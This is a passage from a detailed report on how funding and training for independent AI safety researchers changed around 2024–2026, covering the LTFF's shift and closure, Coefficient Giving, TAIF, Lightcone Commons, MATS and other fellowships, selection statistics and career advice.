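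| A test of how strongly language models pursue goals, by three people | $65,000 | 3 months each | about $7,200 |
| A doctorate on predicting what AI systems will do | $175,000 | 3 years | about $4,900 |
| Replacing parts of a language model with readable code | $6,000 | Weekends only | not given |

The first hypothetical grant would have paid somewhat more than Wentworth's last recorded grant, which was $50,000 for six months. Its imaginary applicant had published at major machine learning conferences and expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150, a much more formal record than the forum posts that had helped Wentworth get his first grant. The fourth applicant had a full-time job in industry and wanted money only for weekend work, so they were taking little more financial risk than Byrnes did when alignment was his hobby.

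None of the four projects was purely conceptual. But the examples are weak evidence of the fund's preferences, because the managers chose them to illustrate borderline cases, not to represent all applications. A reader complained that the fund hadn't marked which ones it accepted. We can tell only that in 2024 the LTFF still took solo research seriously enough to consider a $60,000 stipend borderline, and that a record of published papers didn't guarantee a grant.

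### Fewer beginners, more trained researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund said in late 2024, while asking for donations, that it had historically funded many people who wanted to work on an important problem but couldn't yet contribute. It had made fewer of these early-career transition grants over the previous year or two and expected this to continue.

The main reason was that beginners now had better options. They could learn the basics on a course from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, and then do their first research under a MATS mentor. Companies, universities and governments were also hiring people earlier and training them on the job. The fund admitted that its grantees' experience was often "quite poor", and thought that trainees would probably benefit a lot from mentorship and the support of an organisation.

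Instead, the LTFF wanted to give more to successful mid-career people considering a move into the field. It also wanted to support people who had some training and could already do useful research, "even if they'd be even more productive working for a research-oriented organization". MATS fellows were its main example. More than two-thirds of each cohort usually applied to the fund, and many or most of their applications were competitive. A grant let them do useful work and build a record while they looked for a job.

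This was close to Gleave's bridge funding from 2020, but the fund now expected more preparation. In 2021, Wentworth's readers could study alone for a few months and then apply, but by the end of 2024 the fund was more likely to hope that such people would take a course or join a fellowship first.

One commenter went further, suggesting that in theory Open Philanthropy should handle most early-career grants, including those to MATS fellows, and the LTFF should explore projects that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. This would have made the LTFF less important to trainees but possibly more useful to established researchers with unusual agendas.

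### Independent researchers as a check on AI companies

In the same appeal, the fund gave another reason, besides training, to support people outside the AI companies. The companies paid for much of the technical safety research, which gave them influence over what the field thought about AI risk. People hoping for a job at a company might be reluctant to criticise it. Other large funders were not always well placed to counter this influence, because their donors or project leaders could have investments in AI companies or friends who ran them. The LTFF wanted to fund some research by people who could more comfortably disagree.

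The argument is stronger for some grantees than others. Most fellows in the 2024 MATS extension hoped to join a frontier lab, so they had the incentive that worried the fund. People who intend to stay independent have less to lose by criticising a company, but the fund didn't present them as its typical grantees. Staff at a nonprofit with several donors may be just as free to speak, and they have colleagues to defend them. The argument therefore supports funding from outside the companies, whether the recipient is independent or works at an organisation.

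The Long-Term Future Fund also estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly ten person-years, at about $100,000 per person-year. Split evenly between training and transitions and established researchers, the money would support about 5 to 10 people in training or transition and 2 to 5 established researchers. The fund called this the minimum scale at which it could do its job, and arguably too small.

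The LTFF was a small counterweight. McAleese counted about 600 people working on technical AI safety in 2025, so even five independent researchers would have been less than 1% of the field. The fund had given out $10 million in 2022. It was now explaining to donors why it needed more than $1 million, though it was asking for well over that amount.

The Long-Term Future Fund still invited solo researchers to apply. When it opened its first round of 2025, it named "independent researchers and writers" among the people it frequently funded, along with promising individuals seeking a career change. Applications closed on 15 February, and the managers promised answers by the end of March. They had returned to fixed rounds after a period of accepting applications continuously, partly so that applicants would know when to expect an answer. They kept a faster route for urgent cases, with a substantially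 higher bar. They thought there were now many more good projects to support, but that the money available for them had become scarcer and less flexible.

### What Coefficient Giving pays individuals to do

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, did give money to individuals, mostly to prepare them for a job. Its *support for career development and transitions* lists $6,759,767 in grants from 2022 to 2024, including some to people who planned to work on global risks other than AI. The average of about $2.3 million a year was still large compared with the LTFF's early rounds.

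The programme still exists under the new name. Applicants need only a 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement, a short budget and some documents about their background. *Career Development and Transition Funding* gives the example of someone with a recent physics doctorate who spends six months teaching themselves machine learning and doing interpretability projects. A professor could apply for funding to spend a one-year sabbatical exploring AI safety.

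Bryce Cai, for example, had co-founded a company that made biology software and received such a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety research. Cai planned to work through introductory projects on interpretability and related topics, but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and built a test of how well AI agents can use tools for designing proteins. SecureBio then offered Cai a full-time job. The other three recipients described in *Career Development and Transition Funding* also went on to organisations or a doctorate. Coefficient Giving naturally chose people whose careers had gone well, but its choice also shows what it considers a good result.

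Money for research itself came through a different programme. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for technical AI safety over five months, more than the LTFF gave out in nine years. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants could ask for their own salary for a project of six months to two years, or just for money to use AI models. They first submitted a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks.

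The offer suited independent researchers with an experiment to run very well, but it was less encouraging for conceptual researchers. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked its favourites and warned that three others would face a high bar. One of the three was the design of more transparent models. The other two were conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the kind of research many people had done alone around 2019. The list did include some theory, in the form of mathematical study of why models generalise well or badly. Open Philanthropy said that it had favoured areas its evaluators knew well, and that readers shouldn't take the list as a ranking of importance.

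That call closed in April 2025. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* listed no open call for technical research. It still listed the career programme, and it also offered "capacity-building" funding. Individuals can apply for this funding, but Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says it is mainly for courses, events, writing and similar projects that help the field grow. Someone who has finished retraining and wants another year for research fits neither programme well. They can email Coefficient Giving, but it rarely funds proposals it hasn't asked for and may not reply.

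None of this was for lack of money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and growing the field, and would likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, more than four times everything the LTFF ever gave, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

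Coefficient Giving's main constraint was staff time. To spend $1 billion in grants of the LTFF's average size, it would have to make about 24,000 grants. This gives it a strong reason to prefer organisations, even if it thinks highly of individual researchers. It can give an organisation $20 million after one investigation and let it do the hiring. In September 2026 it also launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for people willing to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The best way for an established researcher with their own agenda to get Coefficient Giving's money may now be through an organisation.

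### Why the LTFF closed

As early as January 2022, people seriously discussed closing the LTFF and having another organisation take over its main functions. Nearly three years later, the fund argued for staying open, partly because many of the proposed replacements had never materialised. Its managers decided to close it in August 2026.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh gave several reasons for the decision and stressed that other managers might not share them all. The most encouraging reason for applicants was the growth in other funders, some of whom were now working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

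Some of the newer money was for research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had announced the first 60 grants from The Alignment Project. In the same month as the closing, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's computing service for safety research on models anyone can download. Neither fully replaces the LTFF for someone working alone, because The Alignment Project usually gives at least £50,000 per project and the computing credits don't cover living expenses.

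The LTFF's managers also had too little time for the fund. It had chosen people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, because they would know the subject better than full-time grantmakers. In 2023 Zhang said some of the fund's past problems arose because Bergal, then its chair, was unsure whether the fund was a better use of her time than her main job at Open Philanthropy. Three years later Parikh thought several managers could do more good elsewhere. Parikh also doubted that spending more hours evaluating applications would help the field much, and thought the field needed people who noticed important things that others had missed.

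The third reason bears most directly on independent researchers. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, and many of the grants Parikh had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for CEA. These included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics. They took disproportionate time, and Parikh had begun to choose which grants to consider partly by what CEA could easily handle. Most of the LTFF's grants did not cause these problems.

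Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new grantmaking platform, shows how another funder handles the legal difficulty. In *Apply for funding*, it tells individuals that it will first work out whether their project counts as charitable. If it does, the platform arranges for a charity to sponsor the project, because some donors can make only charitable grants. Registered charities don't need this step. The extra work is about as much for a $30,000 grant as for a $3 million one, so it is greatest relative to grant size for small grants to people working alone.

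Parikh could have passed the LTFF's name to a new team, but thought the fund's reputation came from the judgement of particular people and that their successors should earn their own reputation. The old managers would keep control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money and give most of it out through Lightcone Commons. The rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). Parikh particularly wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals with promising early projects could apply at any time without an introduction.

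### The Transformative AI Fund

TAIF is based on the view that the field trains people faster than it creates places for them to work. EA Funds says that many fellowships, courses and grants help people learn new skills, but much less effort goes into starting organisations. It expects a lot more money soon, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. Only organisations can absorb money on that scale, since they can hire people and run large projects.

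Many potential founders of new organisations would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. TAIF hopes more of them will try if they can get a small amount of money quickly. Whether a trial project happens can depend on a first $25,000. Most such projects will achieve little, but EA Funds accepts this because it expects a few big successes to justify the rest.

This is very different from the case for supporting independent researchers as a check on companies. Still, TAIF accepts applications from individuals at any time, and it funds both technical research and researcher training. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. At the LTFF's estimate of $100,000 a year, a typical grant would support one person for about five weeks to eighteen months.

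TAIF is looking for new projects, which should suit a newcomer with a specific idea but may be less suitable for someone who wants to continue open-ended research, as Wentworth did in 2021. A researcher can usually describe the next stage of an agenda as a new project, but would then be competing with proposals that might grow into ten-person organisations.

TAIF also began small, with about $1 million, enough for roughly 12 grants of $80,000. Unlike the LTFF, it has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and planned to hire a second full-time grantmaker. If this makes decisions faster, it could help individuals more than a somewhat larger budget would. Lundin's team points out that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. TAIF has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge it by its reports rather than its launch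 announcement.

The expected wave of donations became more plausible that autumn. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven founders intended to give away 80% of theirs. But these donations would tie safety funding even more closely to the fortunes of AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely those companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that several large funders were heavily exposed. One commenter on the draft put the chance at more than 10%. FTX's grants disappeared quickly in 2022, and an organisation with a year's reserves can survive such a loss more easily than a person on a six-month stipend.

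### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

Most of the LTFF's remaining money went to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026. It has no budget of its own, but shows the same applications to many funders and helps them agree on who pays for what.

Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support and says how much it would give each one before moving on to the next. A funder can also rank evaluators, who study applications and draw up their own lists, and let them decide how to spend some or all of its money. When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

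Suppose one funder brings $3 million and another brings $1 million, and both want to support a project that costs $400,000. The budgets are in the ratio 3 to 1, so they pay:

$$400{,}000 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 300{,}000 \qquad 400{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 100{,}000$$

Suppose the project could use $500,000, but the larger funder thinks only the first $400,000 is worth paying. They split that part as before, and the smaller funder pays the last $100,000 alone, bringing its total to $200,000. Fees add 5% to each funder's costs. For a six-month stipend of $60,000, the larger funder would pay $45,000 and the smaller $15,000.

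Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* describes a problem the rule is meant to solve. A donor who likes a project would still rather someone else paid for it, because that leaves more money for things only this donor cares about. If everyone waits, a good project may get nothing. Splitting the cost by a fixed rule removes much of the reason to wait.

The platform has some advantages for people working alone. They fill in one form, which they can update later, instead of approaching each funder separately. No funder can veto another's grant, so a researcher whose agenda most people think is useless needs only one funder or evaluator who disagrees. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, which could support a researcher during the three months between rounds. If one of these people gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards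 the project $40,000, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the budget.

Applicants with no references or reputation may do less well, because evaluators might never read their applications. Habryka understood an earlier system to require evaluators to look at every application, and he didn't want to do the same because it takes time they could spend on the most promising ones. The LTFF's managers, by contrast, aimed to answer everyone.

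Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and hoped to give similar amounts every three months. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the biggest donors, and the LTFF planned to contribute about $2 million. The platform imported most live LTFF applications if the applicants agreed. It stopped taking new applications for that round on 22 August, and the funders had decided on their grants by mid-November. One round of this size is more than the LTFF granted in its best year, but it covers causes from voting reform to research on ageing, and large organisations compete for the same money.

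### Support at the start of a project

These funders were open to solo work. The LTFF named independent researchers in its calls in 2025, and TAIF and Lightcone Commons both accept them. Parikh counted some grants to individuals among the most exciting the fund had made. The fund's managers already had doubts about long-term solo work in 2020, when it was funding many more beginners, so those doubts can't explain why it later funded fewer.

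The main change was in the career stage at which people could get money. A beginner in 2019 might have asked the LTFF to pay for their first attempt at research. By 2024 the fund preferred that beginners complete MATS first, and those who needed money to study were better off asking Open Philanthropy. The LTFF probably became more welcoming to trained people between a fellowship and a job. They made up a large share of its best applicants, and it wanted more of them.

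The people who lost most were probably those who wanted to stay independent for years. Career grants are meant for people at an earlier stage, TAIF prefers new projects, and Coefficient Giving would rather help them found an organisation. Lightcone Commons could still pay for their work if a funder or evaluator is enthusiastic enough, but they no longer have an obvious fund to return to every year. I can't be sure fewer of them get funding, because the LTFF's totals for 2022 and for its whole existence combine grants to individuals and organisations.

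A small new fund for alignment research similarly prefers less established people. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Max Harms, 2026) describes prizes for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it. Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. The prizes averaged around $3,000 per researcher, for work they had already funded in other ways. He deliberately passed over Christiano, Wentworth and others who had already "made it", because he had little money and wanted to spend it on lesser-known scientists.

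## 2025 to 2026: Fellowships with computing budgets become the usual way in

While the LTFF was winding down, MATS was growing fast. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 60 fellows and 15 mentors three years earlier. That autumn, it went from two cohorts a year to three.

MATS fellows get a stipend, housing, meals, travel, an office, a mentor and a research manager. The biggest recent change is in the compute budget. Each summer 2026 fellow had $12,000 for 12 weeks, according to MATS's call for applications. MATS counts four weeks as a month, so this was $4,000 a month. Autumn fellows had $8,000 a month, and for winter 2027 MATS offered up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. The maximum compute budget thus quadrupled in two cohorts, while the stipend rose from $5,000 to $6,400 a month.

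A fellowship can also replace the months that Wentworth's readers were supposed to spend working out what to study. In autumn 2026, a group of MATS mentors from Anthropic began by pitching projects to the fellows, who could also suggest their own. Fellows had about a week to try out projects. From the second week, each fellow worked under the person who had pitched their project, and that person made the main decisions about its milestones.

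Newcomers to conceptual research can use this route too. An agent foundations mentor in the summer cohort wrote that an applicant's suitability was roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. The mentor offered each fellow one hour a week one-on-one and two hours with the group, far more feedback than most people got by posting on the Alignment Forum.

### Who pays for the extension

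In 2024, MATS fellows had to win an outside grant before they could join the extension phase, but this is no longer required. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says the program will arrange funding for their stipend, housing and computing.

MATS probably began funding its extension during 2025. In March, it described an extension of 6 to 12 months without mentioning a grant. Places depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's research plan. By the time applications for summer 2026 closed in January, MATS was advertising the extension as "fully-funded". On an older *Frequently Asked Questions* page, MATS gives dates for the winter 2026 programme but still tells fellows to secure their own funding. The page also contains dates from the previous summer, so MATS may just not have updated the funding passage.

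MATS could afford more by then. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists two donations from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totaling about $15.5 million. We don't know how much of this was for extensions, but the two donations equaled 44% of what the LTFF gave out in its whole existence.

Fellows now need one approval instead of two. In autumn 2025, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest cohort were continuing, and it has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply to continue. The mentor's opinion also matters more, because fellows no longer have to convince an outside funder. The change probably took away many of the LTFF's best applicants.

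Extension fellows are harder to classify than they were in 2024. They still have a lot of autonomy and are responsible for their own progress, but one organisation now chooses them, pays them and provides their research manager. Their position is closer to a fixed-term research job than to living on a personal grant.

### Other fellowships

Several other programmes offer similar support. The Anthropic Fellows Program runs for four months, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship from September to February. Their terms in 2026, with those of MATS for winter 2027, were:

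| | Stipend per week | Compute budget per month | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $1,600, plus housing and meals | up to $16,000 | 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most |
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 | about $15,000 | 4 months, sometimes extended |
| Astra | about $1,940 | up to $15,000 | about 5 to 6 months |

In earlier cohorts of Anthropic's fellowship, over 80% of fellows produced papers and more than 40% received a full-time offer. This is a much better route into a frontier lab than the 2024 MATS extension seems to have been, although Anthropic chose fellows partly with hiring in mind and wants people who would be interested in a full-time job there.

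Astra fellows meet a mentor and a research manager every week, and their host organisations pitch projects to them. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* call also offers help finding a job or starting an organisation afterwards. More than 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety.

OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026, with a stipend, mentors and computing support. It was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work and expected each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) places the fellowship in a wider trend of AI developers paying for outside research through fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships.

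The companies' fellowships don't give outsiders much access to unreleased models. OpenAI fellows get credits for its public models but can't use internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly work with public models. So anyone who worried in 2023 that outsiders were studying outdated systems still has reason to worry. But a mentor inside a company may be able to warn a fellow away from a project that has already failed there.

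These programmes also overlap. Constellation manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship, provides its Berkeley workspace, and hosts OpenAI's fellows. Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini and Ethan Perez are listed as mentors for both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. Someone whose ideas don't appeal to this fairly small group of researchers could easily be turned down by every programme.

Almost all the programmes want people to work full time, preferably in Berkeley or London. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the company can't sponsor their visas. MATS does arrange American visas, and it considers remote fellows and occasionally accepts people for 20 hours a week. Still, Byrnes, who didn't want to move and began by doing research after work, would not have fitted easily into any of these programmes.

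### The cost of computing

On its autumn 2026 terms, MATS offered extension fellows $7,680 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. For six months, this comes to:

$$6 \times (7{,}680 + 8{,}000) = 94{,}080$$

So an extension costs about $94,000 if the fellow uses the whole budget, and computing accounts for just over half. Housing, offices and research managers cost extra.

This changes how many people a small fund can support. The LTFF had estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years at $100,000 each. If each researcher also needs $8,000 of computing a month, or $96,000 a year, the same money pays for about half as many:

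$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000 + 96{,}000} \approx 5.1$$

At $16,000 a month it would pay for only 3.4. A conceptual researcher still costs about $100,000 a year, so a donor could fund two or three for the price of one researcher with a large compute budget. Whether this is a better use of the money depends on what they produce, and nobody has a good way to compare that. Plenty of experiments cost far less, as Nanda's grokking study did.

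Six-month extensions for the 75 people who continued from summer 2025 would cost around $7 million at the autumn rates. The LTFF, which gave out about $10 million in its best year, would have struggled to keep paying for extensions as the cohorts and compute budgets grew.

An organisation can also get computing as a gift. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent, Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. Some companies also offer credits to individuals, but a person working alone has to find and apply for each offer.

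### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed figures on selection come from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or publisher, but someone working at or for MATS probably produced it, because it uses application records and mentors' ratings that normally only MATS would have and recommends changes for the next cohort.

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications to MATS for summer 2025. With 98 researchers in that cohort, the acceptance rate would be 6.7%. This agrees with a separate figure from someone at MATS, who put the rate at about 7% of those who completed every stage.

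The counts seem safer to use than the written conclusions. The same part says that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but its table shows that it fell from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% two years later.

According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then scored these applicants' materials, and 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. In the end, 126 people received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. (MATS didn't let applicants use language models to write their applications, except where a test allowed it.)

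About one applicant in 17 got an offer. In 2022, the first year of open applications, MATS had accepted a third.

On the empirical track, the score that decided who reached the mentors was:

$$\text{score} = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S$$

*R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. Half of *T* came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS multiplied *R* by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen mentors, by 0.85 if it was from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was more distant.

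Suppose MATS marked each skill out of ten. An excellent mathematician from a distant field gets 9 for research, 3 for machine learning, 4 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. A machine learning engineer with directly relevant experience gets 6, 8, 8, 6 and 7 for the same skills. The engineer scores 6.7 overall. The mathematician would score 7.2, but the reduction for distant experience lowers that to 5.4.

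This is a sensible way to find people who can start running experiments within a week or two. It is less suited to finding the outsiders from other fields whom Wentworth hoped to attract in 2021. Mathematics counts for only 7% of the total score.

The formula applied only to the empirical track, and MATS still had a theory track. Of the 687 people who selected theory, 36 got offers (5.2%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who selected empirical work (6.4%). But applicants could select several tracks, so some of those 36 may have run experiments.

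The scores agreed fairly well with mentors' choices. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. This is partly automatic, because mentors never saw most low scorers. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the figure was 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

Fellows' performance after they arrived was much harder to predict. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with mentors' later ratings of fellows' skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them.

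These results probably make selection look worse than it is. Mentors could rate only the people who got in, who had all passed the same filters and so differed less than the applicants as a whole. Still, many of the people who narrowly missed a place would probably have done as well as some who got one. In 2020, when far fewer people were applying, Linsefors made much the same point about jobs.

### Did grants to alumni dry up?

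MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, covers 106 of them. It gives the share in each cohort who said they had received funding after MATS:

| Last phase attended | Replies | Received later funding | Published anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 90% | 70% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6 | 83% | 100% |
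| Extension of winter 2023–24 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Summer 2024 | 11 | 45% | 64% |
| Extension of summer 2024 | 12 | 83% | 83% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 10 | 30% | 70% |
| Extension of winter 2024–25 | 20 | 30% | 75% |
| Summer 2025 | 15 | 20% | 40% |
| Extension of summer 2025 | 18 | 22% | 33% |

At first sight, grants seem to have fallen sharply. In the first three rows together, 18 of 20 people had received funding, compared with 16 of 63 in the last four. The individual percentages are based on very few people (the 90% is nine out of ten), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

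The main problem is that recent alumni had had so little time. The summer 2025 programme ended on 22 August, halfway through the quarter in which MATS ran the survey. Some of its fellows may have answered before it was over, and those listed under its extension can barely have started. The share with a publication also falls, from between 70% and 100% in the first three rows to 40% or less in the last two, probably because recent alumni had had less time to publish.

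The analysis also counts a blank answer about funding as "no", although someone who had just begun an extension might well have skipped a question about what happened after MATS.

Changes in the extension would also have lowered the figures. Extension fellows from the first half of 2024 generally needed a grant to stay on, and all of them reported one. Once MATS paid for the extension, a fellow could continue for up to a year without applying to anyone else. People who get jobs don't need grants either. MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, although this may include people working independently.

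The data may also contain errors. The same table lists all 18 people from the summer 2025 extension as working at frontier labs and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations, when most should have been midway through a fellowship. The accompanying text gives a much lower range for work at safety organisations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%. If the job columns are wrong, the funding column could be too.

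The survey therefore doesn't show whether grants became scarcer. It would be much more useful to know how many alumni applied for a grant within, say, a year of leaving, and how many of them got one.

### Too many would-be researchers?

In 2025 a critic argued in a forum essay that AI safety had built its training almost entirely around research. The critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. Yet leaders in effective altruism had said in a survey that they most needed people with skills in leadership, policy and dealing with the media. After finishing a selective fellowship for school leavers, the critic had expected to move on to the next stage fairly easily, but spent six months being rejected.

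The critic thought this had two bad effects. First, thousands of people competed for research places, and those who failed might conclude that they had nothing to offer, even if they would have been excellent at advocacy or running an organisation. Second, employers filled other jobs with former research fellows because a fellowship was an easy way to show commitment. An experienced manager from the technology industry would struggle to compete with a MATS alumnus who had drifted into management.

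Several readers disagreed about the managers. One, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose the alumnus, because a technical person could learn to manage people adequately but a career manager could not learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation and seen all of them drop out. Another reader said that quite a lot of effort was already going into training for policy work, and that nobody really knew how to train leaders.

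These replies are reasonable for jobs that involve choosing research projects. They are less convincing for press officers or event organisers, and they don't address the number of people being turned away. A reader suggested that rejected applicants do a less competitive part-time project and then reapply, but someone else replied that SPAR, one of the programmes the reader had in mind, was no longer easier to get into.

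In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who want to help the field grow. This partly addresses the problem, whether or not MATS had this essay in mind. If people on this track start organisations, they may hire some of the fellows who now finish without a job.

Another worry is that competition favours people who are good at getting into fellowships. Someone at MATS disputed this in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a reply to a critic of its selection. They wrote that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, based on mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows got and their CodeSignal scores. The unsigned analysis supports this only weakly. It finds that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and that CodeSignal scores didn't predict those ratings. But mentors may have raised their standards as fellows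 got better.

More important for independent research, the reply also conceded that MATS mostly produces "Iterators", its term for people who are good at running experiments within an existing agenda. It produces fewer "Connectors", who develop new agendas by connecting theory with experiments. The share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen over time, although their number had generally risen because the cohorts were bigger.

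Wentworth would have counted as a Connector, and MATS once had an application route for Connectors. According to its older FAQ, applicants could propose their own research instead of applying to a mentor, though this route would probably be more selective. The current FAQ describes only groups led by mentors, each with its own agenda.

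## 2025 to 2026: What one person can still do alone

People the fellowships turn away, or who want to follow an agenda no mentor offers, can still start alone. Advisers encourage this, but they mostly describe a few weeks or months of work that will help someone find a mentor or a job. They say much less about working alone as a career.

### Solo projects as proof of skill

In September 2025 Nanda suggested that people teaching themselves interpretability spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, and switch projects after each sprint unless it has gone very well. If they go five hours without learning anything new, they should probably try a different approach, and after two days they should seriously consider a different project. Someone who followed these rules would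 drop a bad idea long before the researcher in Hobbhahn's account, who was still cutting the project down when the grant ran out.

Nanda thinks good public research is the best credential a newcomer can have, and that readers don't care whether the researcher is at a famous university or has no affiliation. 80,000 Hours reports that DeepMind's safety team, as a rough test for engineers, said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. The site suggests asking for feedback on which papers to choose before spending more than about 100 hours on this.

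In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that to get hired in AI safety, people need research they can show, enough skill at coding or using AI tools, and references from people the employer trusts. Someone working alone can get the first two, but not the references. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that an unknown applicant was "literally a random person from the internet" and took time to vet, while it was much easier to take someone Altair already knew.

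Nanda's solution is to contact researchers who aren't famous. He told 80,000 Hours that people should email the first author of a paper instead of the senior academic at the end of the list. Someone who joined his team in the past six months probably has more free time than he does, and still knows enough to help a beginner. He also recommends starting with a small request, such as a chat about a project idea, because formal mentoring is a big commitment to a stranger. (People who ask Nanda himself for mentoring are told to apply to MATS.)

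Working alone is harder far from other researchers. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called moving to the San Francisco Bay Area "a no-brainer" for anyone in the United States who wants a technical job in the field, partly because people in the shared offices there discuss things they would never publish. But Kidd remembered that many people came to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few got jobs. The host, Jacob Haimes, who lives in Colorado, asked what people who can't or don't want to move should do. Kidd suggested spending three months at a programme in Berkeley or London and then going home, or joining a remote programme such as SPAR.

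Solo projects don't always lead to a job either. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours warned that people without much relevant experience may first need a year in an ordinary job, such as software engineering. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising applicants. Engineering for a large company is hard to practise at home because it means working in a huge codebase with hundreds of other people.

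The choice of topic can be a problem too. Nanda became known for working out exactly how a small network added numbers, but by 2025 he had become much more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, and he now prefers more pragmatic interpretability research. A beginner who copied his 2022 project might learn a lot, but would be following a direction he no longer considers the most promising.

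A solo career can still be a reasonable choice. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but that some of that 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which he called "a fine situation". He thought it was great when a grant let experienced researchers follow their own judgement. For beginners, he recommended independent projects mainly as a way to strengthen an application.

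### Theory without an employer

People who want to develop a new theoretical agenda have few employers to apply to. In Kidd's experience, everyone wants to be the person with the ideas, but hardly anyone wants to hire one. He told Into AI Safety that leaders of safety organisations say they already have more ideas than they can pursue and need people to carry them out. This is good evidence of whom they will hire, but weaker evidence that the field has enough ideas, because someone who founded an organisation to pursue an agenda will want help with that agenda.

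Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, brought up a survey by AE Studio, a company that does some unusual alignment research. It suggested that people in the field thought they were still missing necessary ideas. Kidd doubted that the respondents were typical. He wanted more new ideas, but thought it would be a mistake for people who are good at experiments to stop doing them and look for a new paradigm. On the other podcast, he asked how people who dismiss all the existing approaches and want radically new ones will know one when they see it.

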